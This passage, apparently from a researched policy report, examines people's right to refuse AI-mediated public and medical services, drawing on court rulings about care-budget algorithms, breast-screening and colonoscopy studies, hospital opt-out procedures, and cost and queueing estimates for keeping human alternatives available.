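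Idaho replied that 733 records were enough, and that the average participant spent less than her budget. The judge pointed out that many budgets could still be inadequate even if the average was good. The state's own staff estimated that the formula gave too little to 10% to 15% of participants, which meant hundreds of people, but the state had never checked how many. Idaho used to let a person reconsider the formula's figure, and 62% of budgets went up after reconsideration, but the state had since abolished that step.

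An appeal was a poor substitute. A participant had to show that she needed more money for her "health and safety", a phrase the state had not defined. If she failed at the first stage, nobody told her why. The hearing officer could send the case back but couldn't change the budget. Participants also couldn't use the scored test booklet as evidence, because its publisher wanted to keep it confidential.

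The judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. He ordered the state to produce plans for improving and regularly testing the formula, defining "health and safety", letting participants challenge their test scores, and making sure each had a competent helper before an appeal began. But he refused to rule that every budget cut puts a disabled person at serious risk of institutionalisation.

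Fixing this has taken years. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, the court approved a settlement in 2016 that required a new system. In 2024 it appointed a special master, an official who supervises compliance, to speed things up. Between those dates, Idaho considered a replacement test whose publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. A federal judge ruled in 2023 that keeping the manual from them throughout an appeal "defies logic".

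### Fair process without a right to refuse

The Idaho court went further than the Arkansas courts because it treated the formula's unreliability as a violation in itself, but the remedy was still a better formula and a better appeal. None of these courts held that a client could decline the algorithm and have a nurse set her hours instead.

The claimants did not really ask for that either. The National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* describes a later case in which Nicholas Bessey wants Nebraska to replace its current assessment with an objective and lawful one. This is a sensible aim for a lawsuit, because it would help people who never complain. But a formula that was accurate, tested and clearly explained could satisfy all of these rulings and still leave the disabled person with no say over her support. Critics could make the same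 objection to the computer-generated budgets that Australia plans for its disability scheme.

Bringing back the nurses would not fully meet the objection, because they also set the hours for the client. But a nurse can listen when a client explains why a Tuesday is different from a Wednesday, and change the result. This kind of human override is probably worth more to most clients than a right to refuse the software.

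### Disabled people who prefer the machine

Many disabled people want more automation. A woman with a powered wheelchair and a voice-operated front door can go out without waiting for an assistant. Someone with a speech impairment may much prefer an online form to calling receptionists who hang up. A deaf man may find a chatbot easier to use than a telephone line staffed by a person.

Henry Evans, a Californian who lost almost all movement after a stroke, has worked with researchers on robots that he steers with small head movements. He has used one to scratch an itch and to shave. Without the robot he would have to ask somebody each time, and people get tired of asking for help with an itch.

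This is consistent with the criticism of EVV. Adolf Ratzka, a leader of the independent-living movement in Sweden, has long argued that independence means having the same control over daily life that other people take for granted, not doing everything for yourself. On that view, control of the machine is what matters. Evans decides when the robot moves and can stop it, whereas a client can't turn off a visit-logging app that sends information about her to the state.

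A fair rule should therefore protect people's choice of either a machine or a human carer. Evans would not benefit if a council that promised everyone human contact sent a care worker to scratch his nose. The choice also has to be reversible. If a woman uses a feeding robot at lunch, her funder shouldn't conclude that she never needs an assistant then, since robots break and some days she may want company.

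The rule is harder to apply to budgets. Some of the 43% whose hours rose in Arkansas may well have preferred the algorithm to a nurse who had underestimated their needs. But if clients could see both results and pick one, nearly everyone would pick the higher, and two people with the same needs could get different hours because only one had thought to ask. Disabled people therefore have a stronger claim to refuse monitoring, since their refusal hardly affects anyone else, than to choose how the state divides its money.

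### When opting out is itself a barrier

An opt-out can exclude the people who most need it. Opting out by telephone requires a client to hear, speak and wait on hold. A form requires her to read, and proof of need may require a doctor's appointment she can't get to. In the Idaho case, a service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the budget notice and that none could prepare an appeal without a lot of help. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. They would have had similar trouble with a letter offering an opt-out. Under Article 12, the right response is to give them somebody who can explain the choice and help them communicate their decision, rather than appoint a guardian to choose for them.

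The Eighth Circuit's *Holmes v. Bax* (2026) shows what can happen when people have to ask for help. Missouri's agency required applicants for food benefits to complete an interview, usually by phone, and automatically rejected anyone who had not done so within 30 days. Mary Holmes, who has cancer and a chronic lung disease, called at least eleven times in about a month. She sometimes waited over two hours, never reached anyone who could interview her, and was denied benefits. Andrew Dallas, who has epilepsy, had written on a form that he could not understand things as other people do, and added "Please help!" The agency recognised this as a request for accommodation, but a year later it posted his renewal papers without offering help.

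Dallas won his disability claim even though his benefits never stopped, because failing to accommodate him was itself discrimination. Holmes lost her disability claim. She argued that she could not ask for an accommodation when nobody answered the phone, but the judges noted that she had not asked for one when she visited an office, or explained what she needed because of her illnesses. She won her due process claim because the state had denied her food aid without giving her a real chance to be interviewed. The court also cancelled an order to reform the phone system for everyone, partly because the order went well beyond what the plaintiffs needed.

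Under the ADA, a disabled person generally has to make her need known before a public agency must accommodate it. The agency must then make reasonable changes to its usual procedures, unless these would fundamentally alter the service. Britain's Equality Act 2010 is more demanding, because service providers must anticipate what disabled people will need and adjust before anyone asks. The British approach suits opt-outs much better. A service could accept a refusal by text, by email, in person or through a friend, and take the person's word for it.

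Accommodation law can help a disabled person get around a particular system. A blind man who can't use a triage app could ask for a telephone call, and a client whose paranoia gets worse when she is tracked could ask her state to log visits by landline, which federal rules allow. The law is less likely to free her from visit logging altogether, because federal law requires some electronic record. The service may also choose a different solution from the one she wants, such as an accessible app instead of a person. The adjustment also has to relate to her disability, so the law will probably not help her if she objects to the app only because she doesn't want the state to know where she goes.

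## What does a person lose by refusing?

A person who refuses AI-mediated care may lose nothing she would notice, or she may lose her whole care budget. The loss depends on how well the system works for people like her and what the service gives her instead. The best measurements of this loss come from breast screening.

### A mammogram without AI

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in European screening. In the other, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring mammograms.

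Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. False alarms did not rise significantly, and the number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248.

Finding more cancers helps only if some of them would otherwise have done harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference, 82 cancers against 93, could easily be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that AI let many more cancers through.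 Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it.

On these figures, a woman who asks for human readers only and gets two radiologists runs a risk of roughly 1 in 700 that they will miss a cancer that AI-supported reading would have found that day. This probably overstates the harm. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra ones would presumably have been found at a later mammogram or never caused problems. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. The trial therefore can't show whether refusing makes a woman more likely to die.

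She could lose much more by refusing, depending on how the clinic responds. Only one radiologist read the mammograms of most women in the AI group, and many Swedish regions have begun to adopt AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. If a clinic switches off the software for her without adding a second radiologist, her mammogram gets less scrutiny than those of either group in the trial, and MASAI gives no estimate of what she would lose.

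### When refusing may be safer

Hospitals have also relied on much worse tools. Epic, which held 42% of the US hospital records market in 2024, according to TechTarget, supplied a model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it before anyone independently evaluated it. Researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false, as Sánchez recounts.

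The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes a later study of how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. It did so 87% of the time over the whole hospital stay, but only 53% of the time before doctors had ordered a blood culture, which is barely better than chance. The model seems to have been picking up the doctors' own suspicions. A patient who kept it out of her care would have lost very little and might have avoided needless tests. But she could hardly have known this, since even the staff saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not see the overall error rate.

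A good AI tool can still do harm when it is wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten NHS readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so these figures do not describe daily practice. In MASAI, the gains clearly outweighed any such losses. A woman whose cancer the AI misses would still have been better off refusing, but she can't know that beforehand, so the average result is normally her best guide.

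A person has more reason to distrust a tool's average results if nobody has tested it on people like her. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* found that AI was more accurate than clinicians overall (81.7% against 77.8%), but not when tested in a different city or country from the one where it was developed. In those tests, AI scored 74.1% and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that may be due to chance.

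What a person loses by refusing can also depend on race. The biased prediction algorithm that Ploug and Holm cite used past spending as a measure of illness, although less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Refusing the score would have helped a Black patient only if her doctor could refer her for extra care in another way. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of 27 studies, found that in some settings AI was less likely to detect disease in minority patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on NHS data and found no systematic differences between demographic groups, but the system's thresholds still needed adjusting when researchers ran it at working clinics. A patient could reasonably ask whether anyone has checked the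 tool at her own hospital and, if staff can't tell her, count that in favour of refusing.

A patient may lose less by refusing a language model that advises the doctor than by refusing software that marks a scan. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors apparently made poor use of it. GPT-4 is also an old model by now. Patients will probably lose more by refusing as the models improve and doctors learn when to trust them.

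### Women who paid for AI and women who declined

None of these studies compares people who refused AI with people who accepted it. In MASAI, 172 of 106,106 women declined to take part. They received standard reading, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The Stanford survey of patients' views on AI scribes also excluded anyone who had refused one.

The nearest comparison to refusing AI comes from American clinics that sell it as an extra, for $40 in the cases KFF Health News described. *Patient Self-Pay for AI-Driven Enhanced Review Program in Screening Mammography* reports that ten practices offered a paid AI review to 747,604 women over a year, and 23% signed up. Radiologists found 43% more cancers among women who paid, at 5.95 per 1,000 compared with 4.15 per 1,000 among those who didn't.

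The researchers attributed 22 of the 43 percentage points of that difference to women at higher risk of cancer being more likely to pay, and the other 21 to the AI programme, according to RSNA's *Women Pay for AI to Boost Mammogram Findings* (2024), a press release from a radiologists' society. But the programme also gave women an extra review by an expert radiologist whenever the software and the first reader disagreed, so people may have found some of those cancers. The lead and senior authors worked for DeepHealth, the company behind the programme.

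The women who declined also kept the ordinary service, so the study can't show what happens to someone who refuses a default service. A study of such people would have the same trouble separating the effect of refusing from the reasons for it. If people who refuse are poorer or see doctors less often, they may do worse even if refusing itself does no harm.

### Doctors who are used to the software

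The MASAI comparison depends on radiologists without AI staying as good as they were. A colonoscopy study from Poland gives some reason to doubt this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they used it or not depending on the date of the appointment.

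*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors, all very experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who regularly rely on the software become less focused without it. If so, a patient who refuses AI today gets a worse examination than she would have had before the clinic bought it.

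The study was observational, however, and the software was not the only change. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations almost doubled. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which was also lower than before the clinics had it. Doctors may have become less watchful in every examination, with or without the software, or the heavier workload and different patients may explain part of the fall. The number of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, found per examination hardly changed.

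Two other studies did not find a similar fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they had the software and in 30.0% after they stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI stayed steady, although general improvement over so long a period could have hidden a loss of skill.

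The Norwegian result should reassure a clinic that wants to stop using AI. It is less relevant to a patient who refuses, because her doctor still uses the software with everyone else, as the Polish doctors did. If the Polish result is right, a few refusals a month are also unlikely to preserve doctors' skills, since detection fell even though nearly half the examinations after the change took place without AI.

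### Waits, visits and money

The data on waiting times are much weaker. Patients who avoided the online form at one English surgery waited longer in what had become a two-tier service. But the average waits that services publish, such as those of the Groves Medical Centre and the US Social Security Administration, do not separate out people who refuse, so a patient can't tell whether refusing would add an hour or a fortnight to her wait. People who refuse might even be seen sooner if AI frees up staff. According to AJMC, Gommers said that the radiologists' time saved in MASAI "might shorten the waiting times for patients", but the trial did not show this.

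The number of extra visits depends on what the person refuses. A woman who wants humans rather than AI to read her images needs no second appointment, because the clinic already has them. A Dane who wants paper letters normally has to go to the municipality once. Someone who refuses an online identity check might have to travel to an office every time she needs to prove who she is, which would be a serious burden if she were ill or lived far away.

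The financial loss is easiest to measure when refusing means losing the whole service. An older Australian who refuses the home-care assessment normally forgoes at least A$10,731 a year. An American who declines the AI review of her mammogram, however, saves $40.

These two losses have different causes. The American gives up software that may outperform her radiologist. The Australian loses her care because a rule makes the assessment a condition of funding, and she would lose just as much if the algorithm were useless. Better evidence about accuracy would help the American decide, but only a change in the rule would help the Australian.

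### What refusal does to other people

Hospitals need records from all kinds of patients to build and check their tools. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of them from a minority group. If 30 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900 refuse, the minority's share of the records falls from 10% to about 7.6%. The bigger danger is that people may refuse because a tool has worked badly for them. The remaining records will then make the tool look better than it is.

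A hospital can ask patients separately whether they accept an AI tool and whether they will share their data, so a patient who refuses the tool need not withhold the data too. A woman may well let researchers use her scan and eventual diagnosis to test the software, even if she doesn't want it used in her own care.

Refusals also use staff time. In MASAI, radiologists made about 2.07 readings per woman without AI and 1.15 with it, so each refusal would add roughly one reading. In a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, refusals by 1% of them would add about 920 readings. Most of the trial's radiologists read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, so this is less than a fifth of one radiologist's annual reading. If 20% refused, the extra 18,400 readings could occupy three or four radiologists, who are already scarce.

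Refusing can also have a benefit, because it can expose faults that affect everyone, as complaints did at the English practice that dropped its long triage questionnaire. This works only if the service records why people refuse and somebody reads the reasons. Even then, a hospital can't rely on patients' objections for quality control. Refusals would probably not have exposed the sepsis model's failure, which became visible only when researchers looked at thousands of patients together.

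Harm to others justifies limiting a refusal when particular people would probably go without care they need and the service can't prevent this in a milder way. Suppose a man with a sprained wrist comes to an emergency department and wants the only nurse on duty to assess him at length, without the triage software, while two people with chest pain are waiting. She can make him wait until she has seen them. This protects them, so the department doesn't need to send him home or force him to use the software.

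Typing a note by hand or reading 920 extra mammograms is usually only an inconvenience to the provider. The provider saves less than it had hoped, but no patient is worse off unless the time would otherwise have gone to someone who needed it. If 20% of women refused, however, women with suspected cancer might wait longer for their results. The programme could then reasonably give refusers their results later than other women, provided it had measured the delay rather than only predicted it.

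Losing data is a weaker reason for overriding a refusal. One missing record harms nobody in particular, and a hospital with too few records from one group can invite more people from that group to volunteer.

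## What does a working opt-out need, and what does it cost?

An opt-out works if somebody who uses it gets much the same service at much the same speed, and doesn't have to be unusually stubborn to get it. That takes seven things:

- Notice in time. The service tells her about the system before it handles her case, and early enough for her to think it over.
- A simple way to refuse. Saying no takes about as much effort as saying yes.
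- A record that follows her. The next receptionist and the next department can see what she has refused.
- Trained staff with authority to act. The person she asks knows the procedure and can carry it out.
- Comparable speed and quality. The human alternative is not a slow lane.
- No penalty. She pays no fee, keeps her access to the service, and nobody treats her refusal as suspicious.
- Published figures. The service reports how many people refuse, how long they wait and what happens to them.

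A service can meet six of these requirements and still fail. If nobody can find a person's refusal on the record, for example, that person has to start again at every appointment.

### Twenty-six steps and a notary

The most detailed recent account of a bad opt-out is Alex Rosenblat's *MyChart and a major hospital said I could opt out* (2026), an investigation for the American news site CalMatters, also published by The Markup. It concerns the sharing of health data rather than AI, but a patient who wanted to keep AI out of her care would probably face similar forms and the same front desk, so she would likely run into similar failures.

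Rosenblat registered as a patient at 25 clinics and hospitals in seven states. The worst experience she describes was at University Hospitals in Ohio, where she wanted a second opinion. Under its dense terms of service, the hospital would share her record through Care Everywhere, a network run by the software company Epic, and through a separate Ohio exchange. It would also own any photographs or recordings it made of her. The hospital told her that she could refuse each of these, but finding out how took 26 steps, a notary and a flight to Las Vegas. Forms and websites lacked contact details, customer service didn't respond, and employees gave her wrong information. The hospital still will not follow its own policy of letting patients refuse photographs and recordings.

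So she had notice before the appointment, but no simple way to act on it and no staff member who could reliably help. In May, The Markup (2026) described another form that listed two ways for patients to opt out. One was to follow the instructions on an opt-out form, but there was no link to that form. The other was to agree now and send an email later. The only choice on the last page was "I accept."

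The data-sharing network Care Everywhere is much easier to leave at Duke Health than at UR Medicine. Duke Health's *Opt Out of Care Everywhere* shows patients how to stop sharing and how to rejoin through the online portal. UR Medicine's *Care Everywhere Refusal ("Opt-out")* is a paper form that patients have to post. It says that sharing has already begun and that nobody will remove data already shared. Both hospitals use the same network, so most of the difference must come from how each chose to handle refusals.

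Rosenblat also had trouble with the record of her refusal. Her gynaecologist's forms asked her to let a company called Phreesia use her health data for marketing, and labelled this "Required" although the law makes it optional. She declined, but Phreesia told her she had consented and took 81 days to admit that she hadn't. She could dispute this because she had kept her own copies. She points out in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How one reporter jumped through hoops* that patients need to know what they did not agree to as well as what they signed, and often can't get the records to prove it.

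A speech clinic asked Shira Fischer, a doctor in Boston, to let it record her child's online appointment and use the video for training. The clinic would not go ahead unless she signed. She found another clinic, which a benefit claimant could not have done.

Rosenblat chose where to register and was looking for obstacles, so her experience cannot show how common they are. In The Markup's *All my best tips on how to opt out of data sharing* (2026), she says opting out was sometimes simple.

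### The work of refusing

Public administration researchers call this kind of trouble administrative burden, meaning the learning, paperwork, waiting and stress involved in getting a service or using a right. *Administrative Burden* (2018), by Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, divides it into learning, compliance and psychological costs.

Rosenblat's tips for other patients involve all three. Patients should get the forms a day or two ahead and search them for words such as "restrict" and "withdraw consent". They should arrive about 45 minutes early, ask for paper copies and photograph whatever they sign. They should also keep asking politely, which is harder than it sounds when they depend on the same staff for care.

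Herd and Moynihan argue that such burdens fall hardest on people with the least money, time and health, and that governments sometimes create them on purpose to limit a programme quietly. Rosenblat felt that the Ohio process was designed to stop her. It may have been, but neglect would produce much the same process, and the patient would be no better off.

A burdensome opt-out procedure also lowers the recorded refusal rate. Suppose 5% of patients would decline a system if a receptionist asked them, but only one in ten of those completes the procedure. The recorded rate is then 0.5%, and a manager may conclude that hardly anybody minds.

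Atiku applies the same research to AI scribes and concludes that a patient's consent means little unless the clinic has set aside staff time to write the note by hand.

### A simple cost model

Suppose a service handles N contacts a year, and people refuse the software in a share r of them. Keeping a human route open costs a fixed sum F, whether or not anybody uses it. Each case that a person handles costs d more than the software would have. The total extra cost is then

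F + rNd

and since there are rN refusals, each one costs

F/(rN) + d.

The figures below are invented. The service has 100,000 contacts a year, or about 400 each working day, which would be a very large surgery. The fixed cost is £60,000, and each case costs an extra £7.

| Refusal rate | Refusals a year | Total extra cost | Cost per refusal | Cost spread over all contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
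| 0.5% | 500 | £63,500 | £127 | £0.64 |
| 5% | 5,000 | £95,000 | £19 | £0.95 |
| 20% | 20,000 | £200,000 | £10 | £2.00 |

At a refusal rate of 0.5%, the human route costs 64p per contact when averaged over all contacts, which makes it the cheapest row in the table. It costs £127 per refusal, but only because so few people share the fixed cost.

A manager who wants to close the route should therefore look at the total, because closing it would save only £63,500. British government guidance also supports using the total. *Measuring cost per transaction* tells services to add up their costs across every channel, including help for people who struggle online, and divide by all completed transactions. This gives one average for the whole service, with no separate figure like the £127.

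If 20% of users refuse the service, the objection about cost is much stronger, because £200,000 could pay for other care. But a refusal rate that high probably means something is wrong with the service.

### Real prices

Current official costs for each channel are hard to find. The usual comparison comes from the British government's 2012 *Digital Efficiency Report*, which found that, for some services, the average digital transaction was almost 20 times cheaper than a telephone call, about 30 times cheaper than post and about 50 times cheaper than a meeting. Socitm, an association of council technology managers, estimated that year that contacting a council cost 15p online, £2.83 by telephone and £8.62 face to face. On those figures, d would be £2.68 for a call and £8.47 for a visit.

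Actual savings were smaller than such ratios suggest. According to Government Digital Service (2014), the average cost of a government transaction across all channels fell from £5.01 in the year to March 2012 to £4.65 in the year to September 2013. Digital use rose by about nine percentage points over roughly the last year of that period. Savings are likely to be modest partly because some people have to use both channels. In a 2022 survey of people who had dealt with Britain's tax office both online and by phone, 69% had phoned because they couldn't sort the matter out online (National Audit Office, *Customer service*, 2024).

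These cost figures are more than a decade old, and the government has not properly replaced them. The National Audit Office's *Improving government’s productivity through better cost information* (2025) found that some departments do not know what their individual services cost. A department that doesn't know this can't show that its human route is too expensive.

Staff costs are much better documented. The *Unit Costs of Health and Social Care 2024 Manual* (Jones, Weatherly and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a nurse at a GP practice at £47 an hour in 2023/24, including overheads but not the nurse's original training. At that rate, the invented £60,000 would buy about four-fifths of a full-time nurse and the invented £7 about nine minutes, so neither figure is far-fetched.

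A surgery could do it for less by having a nurse take calls for four hours every weekday morning. That would take 1,008 hours a year, cost about £47,000 and allow about 6,000 ten-minute calls. Each extra refusal costs almost nothing until the nurse's time is full, and then the surgery has to pay for another nurse. Real costs tend to rise in steps like this, although the model assumes they rise in a straight line.

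For an AI scribe, F is close to zero because the doctor is in the room anyway. Her time costs £133 an hour on Jones and colleagues' figures, again excluding training costs. A refusal therefore costs about £18 if typing the note takes eight extra minutes, as one pilot suggested, or about 80p if it takes 22 extra seconds, the average saving per visit at Kaiser Permanente.

Twenty minutes of human review costs £23 if a senior nurse does it (band 7 on the NHS pay scale) and about £44 if a GP does. A service pays this only when somebody asks for a review, so review may well be cheaper overall than keeping an alternative permanently available.

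The extra cost per case may also grow as software takes over the easy ones. At HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax office, calls took advisers an average of 11 minutes 24 seconds in 2019-20 and 13 minutes 48 seconds in 2022-23. The National Audit Office thinks this may be because simple queries have moved online, but it also suggests that advisers may have become less efficient, or that callers who finally get through raise more issues.

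### Why a small queue is slow

The nurse who works mornings is on duty for about 1,000 hours a year. If 500 people refuse the software, she gets a call every two hours and nearly always answers at once. If 5,000 refuse, she gets about five calls an hour, and her callers will wait a long time even though she can handle six an hour.

The reason is that calls don't arrive neatly every twelve minutes. Three may come together, or one may last half an hour, and everybody behind it waits. If calls arrive at random and vary a good deal in length, the standard formula for the average wait, in hours, is

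λ / (μ(μ − λ))

where λ is the number of calls that arrive each hour and μ is the number she can handle. With five and six, the answer is 5/6 of an hour, or 50 minutes.

Suppose ten surgeries put their ten nurses on one line, which gets 50 calls an hour. Each nurse is as busy as before, but a caller now waits only if all ten are talking, and then only until one finishes. The average wait falls to about three minutes. To match that, a nurse working alone could take only 1.4 calls an hour and would be free more than three-quarters of the time.

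The fixed cost of a human route comes mostly from paying a staff member to be available. If a service tries to save money by keeping her busy with other work, people who refuse AI have to wait. The service can reduce the wait by giving her work she can interrupt when the phone rings, or by letting refusers join the main appointment queue once she has sorted their requests.

Large telephone services also slow down if managers cut them before callers have stopped needing them. HMRC, which also pays child benefit, has tried for years to move people online. The average wait for callers who got through rose from five minutes in 2018-19 to nearly 23 in the first eleven months of 2023-24, when advisers answered only two-thirds of attempts to reach them. In 2022-23, customers and their agents spent 7.0 million hours waiting for an adviser, while advisers spent 4.7 million hours handling calls. The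 cost model leaves out this waiting because callers bear it, so a service can lower F by letting them wait longer.

HMRC also played recorded messages that pointed callers to its website, and ended some calls after the message. It did not know how many of those callers solved their problem online. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC later announced changes to its helplines and reversed them a day afterwards. The National Audit Office also found that HMRC's evaluation of earlier trial closures had not adequately assessed the effect on customers. A working opt-out therefore needs published figures, because without them a service can cut its human route without knowing how the cut affects users.

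Waits have since shortened but are still well above the 2018-19 level. The Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson told parliament that the average wait was 18 minutes 38 seconds in 2024-25 and 13 minutes 30 seconds from April to September 2025 (Tomlinson (2025), in *Revenue and Customs*).

### When the software stops working

People who defend staffed routes often argue that everybody benefits from them, because computers fail. An outage in English general practice partly supports this argument.

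On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. It also disrupted EMIS, the appointment and patient record system that most GP practices in England used. NHS England told patients to attend their appointments unless they heard otherwise, and said practices could use paper records, handwritten prescriptions and their usual telephone lines.

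Patients could therefore still reach a person, which would have been much harder at a practice that took requests only online. But the person who answered often couldn't see the patient's records or book an appointment, so besides telephones and receptionists, practices needed a way for staff to work on paper.

A human alternative helps in an outage only if it doesn't depend on whatever has failed. A nurse with a printed protocol can carry on if she still has the skill to sort patients unaided, but a receptionist who types callers' answers into the triage tool can't triage callers while the tool is down.

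A small team can also help only a limited number of people. In the invented service, 400 people make contact each working day. One nurse could take about 45 ten-minute calls in a full day, so she would have to find the urgent cases and ask everybody else to wait. Even this help is valuable, especially in a long outage. After a ransomware attack in May 2021, Ireland's health service shut down its computer systems and hospitals went back to paper. Full recovery took about four months.

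The argument therefore supports keeping staff who can work without the software, but not expecting them to replace it. If the human route is partly insurance for everybody, the whole of F should not be attributed to refusers. Some of it should also be attributed to people who need the same staff because they cannot use a digital service. HMRC estimates that as many as 20% of its customers, about seven million people, may need help online.

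### Who should pay

A government can pay for the human route from general taxation. This is fitting because everybody gets some benefit, and it costs the refuser nothing. But a lightly used service is easy to cut when money is short. HMRC closed its self-assessment helpline for three months in 2023, which freed 350 staff for other work.

A duty to offer an opt-out is harder to withdraw quietly if it is written into the provider's contract. English GP practices are already contractually required to keep their telephone lines open. But the same duty costs a small provider more per contact. A fixed cost of £60,000 comes to 60p a contact for a surgery with 100,000 contacts, and £6 for one with 10,000. A provider that bears the cost also has a reason to make refusing AI difficult, so the contract would need to set a maximum wait and require the provider to publish its figures.

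Pooling staff across a region would reduce both the fixed cost per refusal and the queue. Suppose ten surgeries each have 500 refusals a year. Separately, they would spend £600,000 on fixed costs. If a shared team's fixed costs were £120,000 (another invented figure), each refusal would cost £31 instead of £127. The nurse would be a stranger, though. She might handle a simple question very well but do much less well with a patient whose history only the local staff know.

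The last possibility is to charge the refuser. This has some appeal, since she is asking for something that costs more, but a fee that covered the full cost would have to keep rising as people gave up refusing. If a fee of £127 persuaded four out of five refusers to give up, serving the remaining 100 would cost £607 each, and the fee would have to rise again. Only people with money would still be refusing. A fee of £7, to cover only the extra work, would avoid this problem but could still stop a claimant who has no money left that week. Charging would often be unlawful as well. NHS services in England must be free unless legislation allows a charge, and the GDPR generally forbids organisations to charge people for using their rights, including those in Article 22.

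The best arrangement is probably to fund a shared regional team publicly and have each provider pay the team for every refusal it receives. A surgery that paid £7 per refusal would have a reason to buy software that fewer patients want to avoid. It would also have a reason to discourage patients from refusing, but a much weaker one than if it faced a cost of £60,000.
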